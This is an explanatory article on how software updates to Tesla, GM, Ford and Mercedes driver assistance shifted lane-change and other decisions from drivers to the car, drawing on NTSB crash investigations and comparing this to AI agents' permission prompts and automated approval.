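# How incremental feature releases shift decision authority from humans to AI: the record of driver assistance and what it implies for AI agents

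## What changes hands when a car's software is updated?

Driver assistance technology does part of the driving while a person sits behind the wheel. Simple cruise control, which holds a set speed, is an early form. Many newer cars also steer within their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, and some change lanes. Since 2015, carmakers have added such abilities to cars that people already own through software updates. The software now makes a larger share of the decisions, but the driver's formal role has stayed much the same. The person in the driver's seat must watch the road and is responsible for the driving. Crash investigators, regulators and courts have spent years dealing with the consequences. Makers of AI agents, which act on a person's behalf, are now moving decisions from people to software in a similar way.

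Carmakers deliver new features through over-the-air updates, which are software sent to a car by radio or internet after it is sold. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) explains why older cars were difficult to change after purchase. Each new function required another control unit with its own software, and advanced models could have more than 100 of these units. Newer designs put the functions under a central computer, so the maker can add or change them remotely for years, and an owner may find that a parked car has gained a new function overnight.

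In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot require them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) therefore could only recommend that NHTSA require better driver monitoring in all new cars with driver assistance systems of this kind.

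### Who does what behind the wheel

Driving consists of watching the road, choosing a manoeuvre, carrying it out and checking that it worked. The usual vocabulary for dividing these jobs between human and machine comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineers' association SAE International. The document sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever an ordinary driver could).

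Three ways of dividing the driving between human and system matter most here. Under partial automation (Level 2), the system steers and controls speed, while the human must always watch the road and is responsible for the driving. Under conditional automation (Level 3), the system drives under set conditions, so the human may look away but must take over when asked. In driverless operation, which requires a Level 4 or 5 system, nobody in the car has to supervise or take over.

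| Job | Partial automation | Conditional automation | Driverless operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Driver | System | System |
| Choosing a manoeuvre | Driver, or in some cars the system | System | System |
| Carrying it out | System | System | System |
| Checking the result | Driver | System | System |
| Stepping in when the system cannot cope | Driver, at once and often without warning | Human, when the system asks | System, which brings the car to a safe stop |

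Partial (Level 2) and conditional (Level 3) automation can look identical from the passenger seat, because both steer the car and brake for traffic. But a Level 2 system recognises only some of what is on the road, and the driver has to catch whatever it misses, with no guarantee of an alarm. A Level 3 system has to detect when it is reaching its limits, alert the driver to take over, and keep driving for at least several seconds while the driver gets ready. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart for the public, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

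These levels describe intended roles. The maker assigns the level, and SAE International states that no set of tests could establish it from outside. In this scheme, a driver who stops watching the road under partial automation is still the driver, and someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still the person who must take over. That is reasonable for a vocabulary engineers use to say what they designed, but it makes a car's level poor evidence of what the people inside are doing.

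### One lane change, four ways

A lane change on a motorway shows how the second job, choosing the manoeuvre, can pass from human to machine in small steps.

1. The driver decides to move over, signals and turns the wheel.
2. The driver decides and signals, and the car steers itself into the next lane.
3. The car finds an opportunity to change lanes and proposes it. It moves only after the driver confirms.
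4. The car decides, signals and moves over without asking.

*UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), a set of steering rules that European countries and Japan apply but the United States does not, defined the last three of these as Categories C, D and E. A Category C function performs a lane change when the driver commands it. A Category D function indicates a possible lane change and waits for confirmation. A Category E function keeps finding and completing manoeuvres "for extended periods without further driver command/confirmation". Of the three, the 2018 edition covered only Category C and excluded D and E until specific provisions for them were written.

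Human-factors research has an older scale for the same progression. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used ten levels that go back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. (These ten levels have nothing to do with SAE's six, despite the shared word.)

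Their paper also split the work into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, and let each part have its own degree of automation. The lane change needs this split at step 2, where the human makes the whole decision and the machine does all the steering, so a single number would misdescribe the arrangement. The other steps are easier to place, as step 1 is level 1 and step 3 is a clear example of level 5.

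Step 4 is harder to classify because how much say the driver has depends on where the driver is looking, even though the software is the same. If the driver sees the indicator start to flash and has time to cancel, the car is operating at level 6. If the driver is looking at a phone and first notices the manoeuvre as the wheels cross the line, the car is closer to level 7.

Between steps 3 and 4, the driver goes from making decisions to monitoring the system. A weaker version of this change comes at step 2, when the driver stops steering and starts watching the steering but still decides whether to change lanes. After step 4, the driver is left with the two tasks that Bainbridge (1983) found left for operators in automated plants, which are to monitor whether the system is working correctly and to step in if it is not. Unlike those operators, the driver has no more experienced colleague to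 call, so stepping in means taking over.

How much the driver decides can also vary within step 3. A driver who confirms every proposal by reflex is deciding in form only. Each confirmation can also come to cover more, so drivers may hand over more of the decisions while still confirming every proposal. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets rules for partial automation, lets a series of manoeuvres count as a single one if they follow closely and serve one tactical goal, and gives the example of a lane change combined with crossing an intersection.

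### Authority can move while responsibility stays

Decision authority here means the power to choose an action and carry it out without another party's prior consent. Legal responsibility means having to answer for the outcome to a court, an insurer or the police. A software update can change how much authority the car has, but it does not change the legislation, contracts and court decisions that determine responsibility.

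Regulation No 171 makes the driver responsible for choices that the car may have made. Its introduction states that some Level 2 systems may start manoeuvres on their own and that these manoeuvres should follow national traffic rules. The driver remains responsible whether the driver or the system started the manoeuvre, and there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle". The regulation also defines the planning of manoeuvres as something the driver does. Carmakers' documents likewise hold the driver responsible. The owner's manual for the Ford Mustang Mach-E, as quoted by the NTSB, tells drivers that the system "does not relieve you of your responsibility to drive with due care".

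SAE's levels do not capture this move either, so an update that takes a car from step 2 to step 4 can leave its official classification unchanged. SAE International lists manoeuvre planning among the subtasks of driving, but it assigns levels by other criteria: whether a system steers, controls speed or does both, whether it monitors and responds to the road, whether it can handle its own failure, and whether it is limited to certain conditions. A car at step 2 and a car at step 4 can therefore both be Level 2. Step 4 fits that level awkwardly, because SAE's document describes Level 2 as automating only the innermost loop of driving, the moment-to-moment steering and speed control. But the document's definitions set minimum capabilities, so a Level 2 system may do more.

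The driver can override a Level 2 system at any moment by steering or braking, as both UN regulations require, and so keeps the final say. This is a serious objection to calling the change a transfer at all. The override is valuable, and it makes a supervised car very different from a driverless shuttle, whose passengers can at most demand a stop. But a later veto doesn't protect against inattention the way prior consent does. If the driver's attention lapses at step 3, the car gets no confirmation and stays in its lane, whereas at step 4 it changes lanes anyway. Step 4 is safe only if the car chooses well or the driver is watching, so the case for the update depends on how often at least one of those is true.

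### Where the system works, and what state it is in

An update can also change where the system operates without changing how jobs are divided between driver and car. Every system below Level 5 has an operating domain (or "operational design domain"), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it. SAE International treats this domain as independent of the level, so a system that steers only on motorways in fair weather and one that steers on any road with lane markings may both be Level 2. A release that adds city streets to the domain gives the car many more decisions to make without changing its level.

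SAE's definitions require Level 3 and 4 systems to enforce the limits of their domain, but don't require this of Level 2 systems. At Level 2, the driver decides whether the conditions suit the system, which assumes that the driver knows what the conditions are.

Within its domain, a system also has modes, which determine what it will do and what it leaves to the human. Ford's BlueCruise, a partial automation system, has a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways and a hands-required mode that works on many more roads. In both modes a camera checks where the driver is looking, and in hands-required mode the car also checks for the driver's hands by measuring the force on the steering wheel. According to the NTSB, if the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the system switches to hands-required mode by itself. The dashboard shows a different icon for each mode.

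Some changes of state are harder to see. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in the same Fords does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, so a driver who speeds up from 64 to 66 mph has in effect changed modes. Ford chose this to avoid false alarms, because at long range the system can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warned of the system's limits in general terms but did not state this one.

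Mode confusion is the human's mistaken belief about which mode the system is in, and so about who is doing what. Under Regulation No 171, a system that is "on" may be either active or on stand-by, and on stand-by it does not steer or brake. A driver who correctly remembers switching the system on can therefore still be wrong about whether the car is steering. Updates can add to the confusion because a driver may have learned the modes of a version that the car no longer runs. The regulation requires manufacturers to supply explanatory material, but states that there is no guarantee anyone will read or understand it.

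### Why compare cars with AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. A permission prompt is an agent's request for human approval before it takes a specific action.

The prompt gives the user the same role that step 3 gives the driver, since the software proposes an action and takes it only if a person agrees. Makers of agents now also offer automated approval, in which software, often another AI model, decides whether an action may proceed without asking the human. This is step 4, and it too reaches existing users one release at a time. Cars went through the change first and on public roads, where failures leave wreckage, recorded data and lawsuits, so there is far more evidence about what happened to the people supervising them. The two situations differ, in part because a driver may have only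 a second or two to stop a bad lane change, while an agent's request can wait on a screen until the user is ready to answer.

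## How did updates widen what the car decides?

In October 2015 Tesla sent Model S owners an update that let the car steer itself on motorways. Many of the cars had already had the hardware for months. Tesla began fitting a forward radar, a camera and 12 ultrasonic sensors in October 2014 to allow for the "incremental introduction of self-driving technology" (Bowers, 2015, *Tesla introduces Autopilot Version 7.0*). *Look, no hands! Tesla's Autopilot mode is here* (CAR magazine, 2015) dated the release to 14 October and said up to 60,000 owners could receive it. *These are Tesla's new autopilot features* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) dated it to 15 October and listed parallel parking among the new abilities.

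The main feature of version 7.0 was Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane while cruise control matched its speed to the traffic. The driver still chose every lane change by tapping the indicator, and the car then steered itself across (step 2 of the four-step lane change). Tesla called the package Autopilot and compared it to the systems that airline pilots use in clear conditions. The trade magazine GPS World quoted the company as writing that the driver "is still responsible for, and ultimately in control of, the car".

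Within a year, Tesla also used updates to take back some of this authority. Version 7.1, released in January 2016, limited Autosteer to 5 mph over the speed limit on residential roads and on roads without a central divider. Under version 8.0, released that autumn, drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings to hold the wheel could not use Autosteer again until they had parked. Neither update stopped drivers from using Autosteer on unsuitable roads, though the car went more slowly on some of them.

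### Dropping the lane-change confirmation

Navigate on Autopilot, which Tesla released in late 2018, followed the navigation route from one motorway to the next, took the exits and recommended lane changes. According to Gardner Web's *Tesla Autopilot Gains Lane-Changing, Nav Capabilities*, drivers could choose settings from mild to "Mad Max", which determined how much slower the traffic ahead had to be before the car suggested overtaking. The car waited for the driver to approve each suggestion with the turn signal, so the system had moved to step 3. Tesla already expected later versions to start and finish these manoeuvres by themselves.

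About five months later, on 3 April 2019, Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* announced a setting called "Require Lane Change Confirmation". If the owner chose "No", the car changed lanes unless the driver stopped it. Electrek, an electric vehicle news site, reported that members of Tesla's early access programme had received this version a month before everyone else.

The car displayed a message on the screen before changing lanes. Owners could add a chime and, in cars built after August 2017, a vibration in the steering wheel. The driver could cancel the lane change by moving the turn signal or pressing a notice on the touchscreen. The car would change lanes only if it detected the driver's hands on the wheel.

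Requiring hands on the wheel was a real safeguard, but it showed only that someone was there. That person might have looked in the mirror, or might have been reading a message on the centre screen. Flicking the indicator, the confirmation it replaced, had shown that the driver agreed to a particular lane change at that moment.

The same update let owners set Navigate on Autopilot to switch on automatically whenever they entered a destination and used Autopilot on a motorway. For owners who chose this, a standing preference also replaced the decision about whether to use the feature on each trip.

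Tesla left the confirmation on by default. According to *Navigate on Autosteer*, a page of Tesla's US owner's manual, the driver confirms a lane change with the indicator or the stalk unless the owner has turned that requirement off. European owners could not turn it off. According to Tesla's *Navigate on Autopilot*, they must confirm, and a reminder chime sounds if they do nothing for three seconds. The 2018 edition of the UN steering rules had no provision for a car that changes lanes without the driver's command. Owners of much the same car could therefore be at different steps depending on where they lived.

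Tesla gave its evidence for the change in the April 2019 announcement. Drivers had covered more than 66 million miles with Navigate on Autopilot, and the cars had completed more than 9 million suggested lane changes. Testers and early access members had driven more than half a million miles with lane-change confirmation turned off. After reviewing cases in which drivers took over, Tesla concluded that both versions "offer comparable levels of safety" when "used properly".

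The evidence is much stronger for the version with confirmation than for the one without. Nine million lane changes in 66 million miles is about one every seven miles. At that rate, the half-million miles without confirmation included roughly 70,000 lane changes, which is enough to find common faults. But half a million miles is far too few to compare crash rates, since American drivers at the time averaged about one police-reported crash over that distance.

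Tesla also left out how many suggestions drivers had turned down, which would have been the best guide to how much the confirmation mattered. If drivers almost never refused, either the car was choosing well or they were approving by reflex, and either way the prompt added little. If they refused one suggestion in twenty, their judgement was stopping many choices the car would otherwise have carried out.

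The words "used properly" also weaken Tesla's conclusion, because they exclude cases where the driver is not watching, which is when the confirmation matters most. Reviewing takeovers misses the same cases, because a driver who never noticed a bad lane change would not have taken over.

### From motorways to city streets

In April 2020 Tesla extended its driver assistance to traffic lights and stop signs in the United States. At first the car slowed for every light it detected, including green ones, and stopped unless the driver pressed the accelerator or a stalk to confirm it should continue. This was irritating, and a car that stops at a green light risks being hit from behind. But if the driver wasn't paying attention, the car would stop at the line. Later that year Tesla dropped the confirmation for some green lights, for instance when the car was following another vehicle straight across.

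The larger change came in October 2020, when Tesla gave a small group of owners Full Self-Driving Beta. It could turn at junctions and choose lanes on city streets under the driver's supervision. In 2021 Tesla began admitting more owners based on a score it calculated from their driving. In November 2022 it dropped the score requirement and offered the software to anyone in the United States and Canada who had bought the package and asked for it.

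Tesla replaced "Beta" with "(Supervised)" in the name of its Full Self-Driving software in 2024. According to the release notes in *Version 2024.20.15*, collected by the Tesla software tracker Tessie, the car would then change lanes, choose between forks in the road, steer around other vehicles and objects, and turn left and right "under your supervision". Tesla added that these features did not make the car autonomous and told drivers not to become complacent. By December 2024, the car could also leave a parking space, reverse, and park at its destination, according to Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024).

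After these releases, the driver's remaining choices were mostly general ones. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page in a recent Model Y manual, says the owner can pick a speed profile and decide whether the car may use carpool lanes. The car makes the individual decisions within those preferences. An older Model S page with the same title describes the computer as designed to "make decisions to safely guide you to your destination". There, Tesla also requires the driver to be fully attentive and keep their hands on the wheel.

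Speed is one of the decisions that a profile covers. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the version approved in the Netherlands could travel at up to 50% over the speed limit it detected. Germany's transport ministry agreed with Tesla on a margin of 10% and will support that figure in the EU-wide approval process. The ministry also holds that the driver remains fully responsible for the car, so under either margin the software may choose a speed for which the police would fine the driver.

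### From hands on the wheel to eyes on the road

While the car took on more manoeuvres, Tesla also changed how it checked on the driver. For years, the main check was whether the driver applied a little force to the steering wheel every so often. If the car detected none, it displayed reminders, which owners called the "nag".

In the winter of 2022–23 a Twitter user suggested that people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with Full Self-Driving should no longer get these reminders. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed and said an update was coming. Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, reported that the regulator was looking into the plan, which was to check drivers less because they had more experience. Experienced drivers do know more about what the system handles badly, but they may also have learned that watching is rarely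 necessary.

Tesla generally relaxed the steering-wheel reminder in June 2024 with version 12.4.1. The reminder no longer appeared as long as the cabin camera could see the driver's eyes, which ruled out sunglasses and low-brimmed hats, according to Tesla North's *2024.15.5 Release Notes* (2024). Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* says the car went back to checking the wheel when the camera could not see well enough. Drivers who ignored several warnings received a "strikeout" and lost the feature for the rest of the trip. After five strikeouts, Tesla suspended it for about a week.

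In its notes for the same release, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.5*, Tesla still told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and banned hand-held devices. But the car no longer enforced the hands-on-wheel rule when the camera could follow the driver's eyes. This change also loosened the condition Tesla had attached to automatic lane changes in 2019.

A good argument for the switch is that a camera measures more directly than a force sensor whether the driver is watching the road, since someone can tug at a wheel while reading a phone. But a driver whose hands are in their lap needs longer to correct the steering, and a camera that tracks the eyes cannot detect whether the driver has understood what is ahead.

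The dispute then turned to phones, after Tesla launched version 14 in October 2025. Musk told shareholders that November that Tesla expected to let drivers text within a month or two. In December, a user on X asked whether version 14.2.1 allowed it, and Musk replied that it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. Nearly every US state bans texting at the wheel. A carmaker's software cannot lift the ban, but it can stop warning drivers who text.

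NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain contradictions of this kind. In a letter about a function for drivers the car presumes to be drowsy, NHTSA asked whether Tesla stood by the instruction in its manuals to hold the wheel and stay attentive. It also asked how Tesla reconciled that instruction with the function and with "conflicting public statements". The agency worried that the function would encourage tired or impaired people to use the system.

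Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla, wrote that the company had reportedly scaled back driver monitoring in earlier releases and then tried to tighten it with version 14.3.3 on 3 June 2026. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes how, by August, some owners were posting videos of themselves sleeping, playing games and watching television while the car drove. The videos show that people can defeat the monitoring, but they don't show how many do.

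### Where Tesla's timetable stands

As of December 2026, customers' Teslas still need a supervising driver. The newest release, version 15, began reaching its first users in North America on 21 November. Tesla advertises a 25-fold improvement in how the release handles critical safety situations, but Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, pointed out that the company had not given the baseline for this figure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026) that the figure measures drivers' interventions and does not mean 25 times fewer crashes, and that the driver must supervise continuously.

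Musk has moved his forecast for unsupervised driving from one version to the next. Version 14.3 had been "supposed to be the last big puzzle piece", but by April 2026 he expected the breakthrough in version 15, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026). In October, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said customers' cars would get unsupervised driving in the second quarter of 2027.

From that date, owners' cars would drive unsupervised only where Tesla's robotaxi service runs, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). Owners would first add their cars to the robotaxi fleet, which Tesla manages. In October the service ran in six US metropolitan areas. Most of its zones covered small parts of a city, and the cars kept largely to slower roads. In the San Francisco Bay Area every car still had a safety driver. An owner who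 joined would give up the job of watching the car, and Tesla would also run the operation.

On 3 December Musk told shareholders that they could be 99% confident of unsupervised driving working "everywhere on Earth next year". *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that this was a personal forecast, separate from the company's guidance and from any regulator's approval. Elluswamy's much narrower statement, which names a quarter and a place, is the better guide to what Tesla plans to release first. *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that 1.7 million people worldwide now pay for Tesla's supervised system.

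### Ford, GM and Mercedes started with the road

General Motors let drivers take their hands off the wheel from the start when it introduced Super Cruise on a Cadillac in 2017, but only on divided highways that it had mapped in advance. From the first model onwards, a camera tracked the driver's head and eyes. The system did not change lanes at first. GM added lane changes at the driver's command for 2021 models and automatic ones for 2022 models, while it extended the map from about 130,000 miles of road to several hundred thousand.

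Ford followed a similar path with BlueCruise, which it launched in 2021, partly as an update for cars already fitted with the hardware. At first the driver made the lane changes. Version 1.2, in 2022, let the driver request a lane change by tapping the indicator. The system could also suggest one when traffic ahead was slow. Version 1.5, which arrived with 2025 models, could move around slower traffic without the driver's confirmation.

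By 2025 all three American companies had reached step 4, but they had relaxed different restrictions first. Tesla let the car steer on almost any road with usable markings, but for years required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. GM and Ford let drivers take their hands off the wheel early on, but only on roads the companies had mapped. The software enforces this limit, so the driver does not have to judge whether a road is suitable. The limit does not help with a stopped car or a work zone on a mapped road.

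Mercedes-Benz is the exception, because it changed the human's role. Drive Pilot, on sale in Germany from 2022 and later in Nevada and California, is a conditional automation system (Level 3), so the driver may look away, and Mercedes accepts some liability while the system is driving. But Mercedes tightly restricted when the system could be used, at first only in dense traffic on certain motorways at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). It later raised the speed limit in Germany to 95 km/h. The press reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class for the time being, because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to develop.

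Drive Pilot stays in its lane, and a driver who wants to change lanes has to take over. A Mercedes therefore has less authority on the lane-change scale than a Tesla or a Ford, even though its driver may watch a film and theirs must watch the road. Mercedes let its car make few decisions and took responsibility for supervising them, while the others let their cars make many and left the supervision to the customer. Tesla's plan for 2027 resembles the Mercedes approach in one respect, since it removes the human supervisor but shrinks the domain from "almost anywhere" to a few zones.

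### The case for gradual release

One reason carmakers work this way, besides being able to sell an unfinished product, is to collect data. Customers drive much further than any team of test drivers, in more places and worse weather, and they run into rare situations that engineers would not think to stage. King reports in *Tesla rolls out Navigate on Autopilot with lane-change guidance* that Tesla was citing more than a billion miles of real-world driving by late 2018. Tesla now uses its customers' route choices to train version 15's navigation near the start and end of a trip.

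Apart from any immediate safety benefit, asking drivers to confirm lane changes gives the maker useful information. Each time a driver declines a suggested change, the maker learns of a case in which the car and a human disagreed, before the car has begun the maneuver. Months at step 3 are therefore a sensible trial for step 4. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and never sold customers a supervised system, had to gather its experience with its own fleet and staff.

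Tesla also argues that people should not have to wait for a finished system to get the benefits of a partial one. In 2015 it promised to relieve drivers of the most tedious and potentially dangerous parts of driving. At the 2026 shareholder meeting, Musk claimed that the technology could save a million lives a year. If a supervised car is safer than an ordinary one, each year of delay leads to avoidable deaths. But the car has to be safer with a supervisor who behaves as real supervisors do.

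Incremental releases also give makers feedback and a chance to correct mistakes. Releasing to an early access group first limits the damage from a bad version, and the restrictions of 2016 show that a maker can withdraw an ability within months of granting it. Owners can often leave off a feature they dislike, as they could with lane changes made without driver confirmation.

Feedback from volunteers is limited as evidence. People who sign up for early versions tend to be keen on the technology and may watch it more closely than later users do. They also report only what they notice. Tesla's customers said in 2019 that Navigate on Autopilot made motorway driving "more relaxing, enjoyable and fun". That is a good reason to buy the feature, but a driver who is more relaxed may also be less alert. Drivers in neighbouring lanes share the risk of each trial and cannot opt out.

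### The releases against the four steps

The table places each release on the lane-change scale, which runs from the driver doing everything (step 1) to the car going ahead by itself (step 4).

| Release | What the car newly decided or did | What the human still had to do | Lane-change step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla version 7.0, 2015 | Steered within its lane | Watch; command each lane change | 2 |
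| Tesla versions 7.1 and 8.0, 2016 | Nothing new; Tesla added a speed cap and a lock-out | Same, with penalties for ignoring warnings | 2 |
| GM Super Cruise, 2017 | Steered hands-free on mapped highways | Watch; change lanes | 1 |
| Tesla Navigate on Autopilot, 2018 | Chose when to suggest a lane change | Watch; hold the wheel; confirm | 3 |
| Tesla Navigate on Autopilot, 2019 | Began lane changes if the owner had switched off confirmation | Watch; hold the wheel; cancel bad changes | 4 (3 by default) |
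| Tesla traffic-light control, 2020 | Stopped at lights and signs | Watch; confirm before crossing, later only in some cases | Unchanged |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta, 2020 to 2022 | Chose lanes and turns on city streets | Watch; hold the wheel; intervene | 4 |
| GM Super Cruise, 2021 and 2022 models | Changed lanes on command, then by itself | Watch | 2, then 4 |
| Ford BlueCruise, 2021 | Steered hands-free on mapped highways | Watch; change lanes | 1 |
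| Ford BlueCruise 1.2, 2022 | Changed lanes on request and suggested changes | Watch; request or confirm | 2 and 3 |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, 2022 | Drove in slow motorway traffic and monitored the road | Take over when asked; change lanes | 1 |
| Tesla version 12.4.1, 2024 | Nothing new; the camera replaced the wheel as the main check | Watch; hold the wheel, by written rule only | 4 |
| Tesla version 13, 2024 | Left parking spaces, reversed and parked | Watch; intervene | 4 |
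| Ford BlueCruise 1.5, 2025 models | Moved around slower traffic by itself | Watch | 4 |
| Tesla version 15, 2026 | Chose routes near the start and end of a trip from other drivers' habits | Watch; intervene | 4 |

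## What did crash investigators find?

Seven months after Tesla released Autosteer, a Model S that was steering itself drove under a truck's trailer in Florida, and its driver died. The NTSB investigated that crash, and later three more involving Teslas and two involving Fords. In all six, a partial automation system was controlling steering and speed.

| Crash | Car | What it hit | Speed (limit) | Deaths |
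|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Tesla Model S | Truck crossing the road | 74 mph (65) | 1 |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | Tesla Model S | Parked fire engine | 31 mph, in slow traffic | 0 |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | Tesla Model X | Crash cushion in front of a concrete barrier | 71 mph (65) | 1 |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Tesla Model 3 | Truck crossing the road | 69 mph (55) | 1 |
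| San Antonio, Texas, February 2024 | Ford Mustang Mach-E | Stopped car | 74.7 mph (70) | 1 |
| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, March 2024 | Ford Mustang Mach-E | Two stopped cars | 72.4 mph (45) | 2 |

For each crash, the NTSB names a probable cause and any contributing factors. It doesn't assign legal blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Its investigations of these six crashes can show how supervision failed, sometimes second by second, but not how often it fails, because they leave out the trips on which a driver noticed the car's mistake and corrected it. NHTSA's later review of 956 crashes has the same limitation.

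### Williston: 25 seconds in 37 minutes

The Tesla was heading east on a divided highway in clear daylight when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. A witness driving behind the truck had seen the Tesla coming for several seconds and thought it would need to slow down, but neither the driver nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and travelled another 910 feet.

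The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) relies mostly on data the car had stored. Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. At one point it detected no hands for nearly six minutes. The driver's last action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the crash.

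During the trip the car displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, and six of those times it then sounded a chime. The warnings never escalated to the second, louder chime, so the driver evidently responded to each one and then let go again. According to the owner's manual, he had to keep his hands on the wheel at all times, but the software allowed him to drive for minutes without touching it, and he kept to the software's limit.

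The manual also said that Autosteer was for roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, but this highway had side roads and crossing traffic. Tesla's software classified roads to limit speed, but it did not block Autosteer on unsuitable ones. It classified this highway as "preferred" and would have allowed cruising at up to 90 mph.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

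Tesla replied publicly in 2016 that this was the first known death in more than 130 million miles of driving with Autopilot, compared with one death for every 94 million miles in the United States overall. One death is too few to establish a rate, and the national figure covered older cars and every type of road. Tesla also tightened the warnings. Before the crash, a driver traveling faster than 45 mph could take their hands off the wheel for up to five minutes before the first warning. The September 2016 update cut this to two minutes on preferred roads, or three behind another vehicle. It also locked drivers out after three warnings, so a driver who set off six chimes in one trip might have lost the feature.

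### Three more Teslas

In Culver City, a Model S was following another car in the carpool lane of a motorway. When the car ahead changed lanes, the Tesla sped up towards its set speed and hit a fire engine parked at the scene of an earlier accident. Nobody was hurt. Autopilot had been on continuously for 13 minutes and 48 seconds, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 51 seconds of that time. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, the system's design, and the driver's use of it against Tesla's guidance.

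The Mountain View crash differed because the car steered itself into danger. Where an exit lane split from the motorway, the Model X followed the wrong line into the wedge of road between them, accelerated, and hit a crash cushion that an earlier collision had already crushed. The driver had been playing a game on his phone and wasn't watching for the fault, even though he had told family and a friend that the car had steered wrongly at the same place before.

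Tesla announced that the driver had received several warnings earlier in the trip and had a clear view of the barrier for about five seconds before the crash. Both statements were true, but the last of those warnings came more than 15 minutes before the crash. The NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation for publishing such details early. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the car's steering first, followed by the driver's distraction and overreliance on driver assistance. It named weak monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. It also recommended that phone makers lock distracting functions while a person is driving.

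The Delray Beach crash closely resembled the one in Williston. A Tesla on a highway with crossing traffic drove under a truck that had failed to yield, and the Tesla's driver died. He had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds earlier, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last eight. So he hadn't been lulled by a long, uneventful stretch of automated driving on that trip, though he may have learned to trust the system on other trips. The NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot. This time it also listed as contributing factors Tesla's failure to limit where the system could be used and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such limits.

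### How BlueCruise measured attention

BlueCruise had a road map and an eye-tracking camera as safeguards, which the Teslas in these crashes lacked. Both Fords still crashed in hands-free mode on approved roads, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

In San Antonio, a Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. According to the NTSB, the monitoring worked as follows:

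1. The camera estimated where the driver was looking, and only the windscreen counted as watching the road.
2. After five unbroken seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver received a warning on the dashboard, in most cases with a chime.
3. If the driver still didn't look up, the warnings became more urgent, and eventually the car slowed to about 6 mph or stopped.
4. Any glance at the windscreen lasting at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the five-second timer.

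Because of the fourth rule, a driver could in principle look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five without receiving a warning. In the last five seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver alternated between the screen (1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). His three glances at the road totalled one second, and each was too short for him to recognise a stationary car. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

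The driver received two warnings in the last 30 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculated that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of those 30 seconds. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and the car's software had also classified him as attentive.

Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, has stricter rules. It gives its top ratings only to cars that warn drivers when their glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver exceeded that threshold, but another warning might not have prevented the crash, since he had already looked up after two warnings and then gone back to the screen.

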